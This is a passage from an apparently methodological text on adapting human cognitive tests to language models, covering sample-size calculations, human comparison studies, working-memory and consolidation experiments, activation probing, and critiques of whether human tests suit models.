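where p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.7 and p is their average, 0.75. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is about 293 problems per condition.

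That is enough to show that verbal accuracy falls, but not to show that it falls more than picture accuracy. The interaction combines four percentages, each with its own random error. Using the percentages in the table, it requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.16) / 0.10²

or about 540 problems in each combination of problem and writing.

A study that fails to find the interaction has not necessarily refuted it. If the true interaction is zero, a study with 293 problems per combination would exclude the predicted 10 points only about half the time, because its 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 10 points either side of the result. With 600 problems, the interval extends about 7 points, and the study has a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point interaction if there is one, and of excluding it if the true interaction is zero. The researcher should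 fix the size of the predicted interaction before the experiment, because any study could miss a small enough one.

Testing a model on 600 problems of each of the two kinds in all four conditions produces 4,800 answers. Using the same problems in every condition usually makes the test more sensitive, since a hard problem is hard in all of them. Asking the same question again adds little information, especially at a low temperature, where the model will mostly give the same answer.

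### Testing people on the same problems

People should solve the same problems, because we don't know in advance whether speech matters for these particular ones. They might describe the arrows to themselves as "left, then up", and counting aloud would then harm their performance on the picture problems too. If people don't show the interaction, it is not a signature of inner speech in this test, and its absence from the model is not evidence that the model lacks inner speech.

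Volunteers could reason aloud, work silently, tap or count aloud. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough recommend pairing a speech task with a non-verbal one, such as tapping in a spatial pattern. They mention that some studies add a third task, producing random numbers, to occupy the central executive as well. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* reports that researchers use many different speech tasks and that choosing between them can be hard. It makes sense to try more than one speech task, and more than one kind of text for the model to copy.

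People and models should be tested under conditions that are as similar as possible. Wang and colleagues showed people digits on a screen instead of reading them aloud, so that the human test was closer to the text that models received. Researchers also need to recruit more people than they plan to analyse, because checks can exclude many of them. Emura and Sugawara recruited 33 people, but only 14 remained after the same kinds of checks they had applied to the models. With sums to solve, these 14 were 82 per cent accurate on plausible sentences and 75 per cent on implausible ones, compared with 95 and 92 per cent without sums. The direction of the effect matched earlier research, but the group was too small for a statistical test.

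### The same procedure for working memory and consolidation

One possible claim about working memory is that similar items compete when a model needs one of them. Alternatively, the model might be reading back from the text or doing a different task. If items compete in n-back lists of 24 invented symbols at every N, wrong "match" answers should cluster on lures and become more common as N rises. The comparison fails if accuracy stays level or if the wrong answers are spread evenly over all the non-matches. A second memory task needs a control with as much text but nothing to remember. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) used such controls while models counted, running each condition five times. With these controls, the models' counting limit stayed at 90 to 103 per cent of its normal level, so extra text alone had little effect. The study excluded GPT-5.6 Terra because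 its calibration had left it with almost no load.

A claim about consolidation might be that an offline process lets a model infer relations it never read. To test this, the researcher trains two copies of a model on neighbouring pairs from invented rankings of seven items, then runs the offline process on one copy and spends the same amount of computation on ordinary practice for the other. The researcher tests both copies on pairs that were not neighbours, leaving out the first and last items of each ranking and keeping all training text out of the context window. Both copies then learn a competing ranking, and the researcher measures which forgets less. The comparison fails if ordinary practice does as well as the offline process on both measures. Each ranking provides only six suitable pairs, so 293 questions would take 49 rankings. The researcher also has to repeat the training several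 times, because all the questions in one run depend on the same set of weights.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Some competing explanations predict the same answers in every condition a researcher can arrange. A model that answers a two-step question without writing anything first may have worked through the middle step or learned the answer directly. Asking the model which it did doesn't resolve this because, as Comșa and Shanahan point out, it may only imitate people's accounts of themselves.

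Researchers then have to examine the model's activations. Brauer and colleagues did this with questions that ask for the sum of two facts. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly after a row of dots, its activations still contained both facts but not their sum. The model had found the facts but failed to add them, whereas the wrong answers alone might have suggested that it didn't know them.

They also tested whether the activations at the dots affect the answer. They used pairs of questions that asked the model to add the same number to two different facts, and replaced the key-value cache entries for the dots in one question with those from the other. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. The dots therefore held information that influenced the answer but seldom determined it.

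Measures based on a model's activations need controls too. Gupta and colleagues point out that accuracy alone can't distinguish a hard problem from a badly presented one or from a failure to follow instructions. They trained a small classifier to detect, from activations before the model answers, whether a prompt carried extra load. It recognised prompts with a second task almost perfectly, but so did a simpler probe. A second task may be easy to recognise in the activations whether or not it makes the first task harder for the model.

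Behavioural tests are enough to find out whether a model will make mistakes in a particular job, and Ivanova accepts tests of closed models for such practical purposes. Testing whether a model's errors have the same cause as people's usually requires intervening inside the model.

### Are human tests the wrong instrument?

Some researchers doubt that human tests suit models, however careful the design. *CogBattery* adapted 13 human tasks, and most of the adapted versions dropped the time limit or left the material in view. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviews 52 studies of how to evaluate AI, concepts validated on people may not apply to AI systems.

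*CogBattery* sorts its tasks into five groups by the human capacity they are associated with, such as working memory or cognitive control. If those capacities existed as separate abilities in models, a model's scores on some tasks in a group should help to predict its scores on the others. The groups predicted scores no more reliably than random groups of the same size, and much of the variation between models was closely tied to model size.

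*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects more broadly that systems built very differently from people can closely match human behaviour, so a match is weak evidence about cognition unless the system also works under human-like constraints, such as limited memory and learning from experience as it happens.

These are good reasons not to treat a model's n-back score as a measurement of its working memory. They apply less to an experiment like the one on inner speech, which uses human tasks only to create conditions where rival explanations predict different results. It doesn't assume that the tasks measure the same thing in models, and a difference from people can be as informative as a match. *CogBattery* includes a text version of the Stroop task, in which the subject names a colour and ignores a word that may spell a different one. Conflict between the two lowered accuracy from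 98 to 93 per cent in people and from 93 to 56 per cent in models. Both show the classic effect, but models answered with the word itself 38 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people.

Requiring human-like constraints is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether models think as people do, but too strict for someone looking for a functional analogue. Researchers can also design tests that would be impossible with people, such as copying a hangman dialogue partway through and continuing each copy separately. The prediction that all the copies should agree still comes from what people do when they keep a word in mind.
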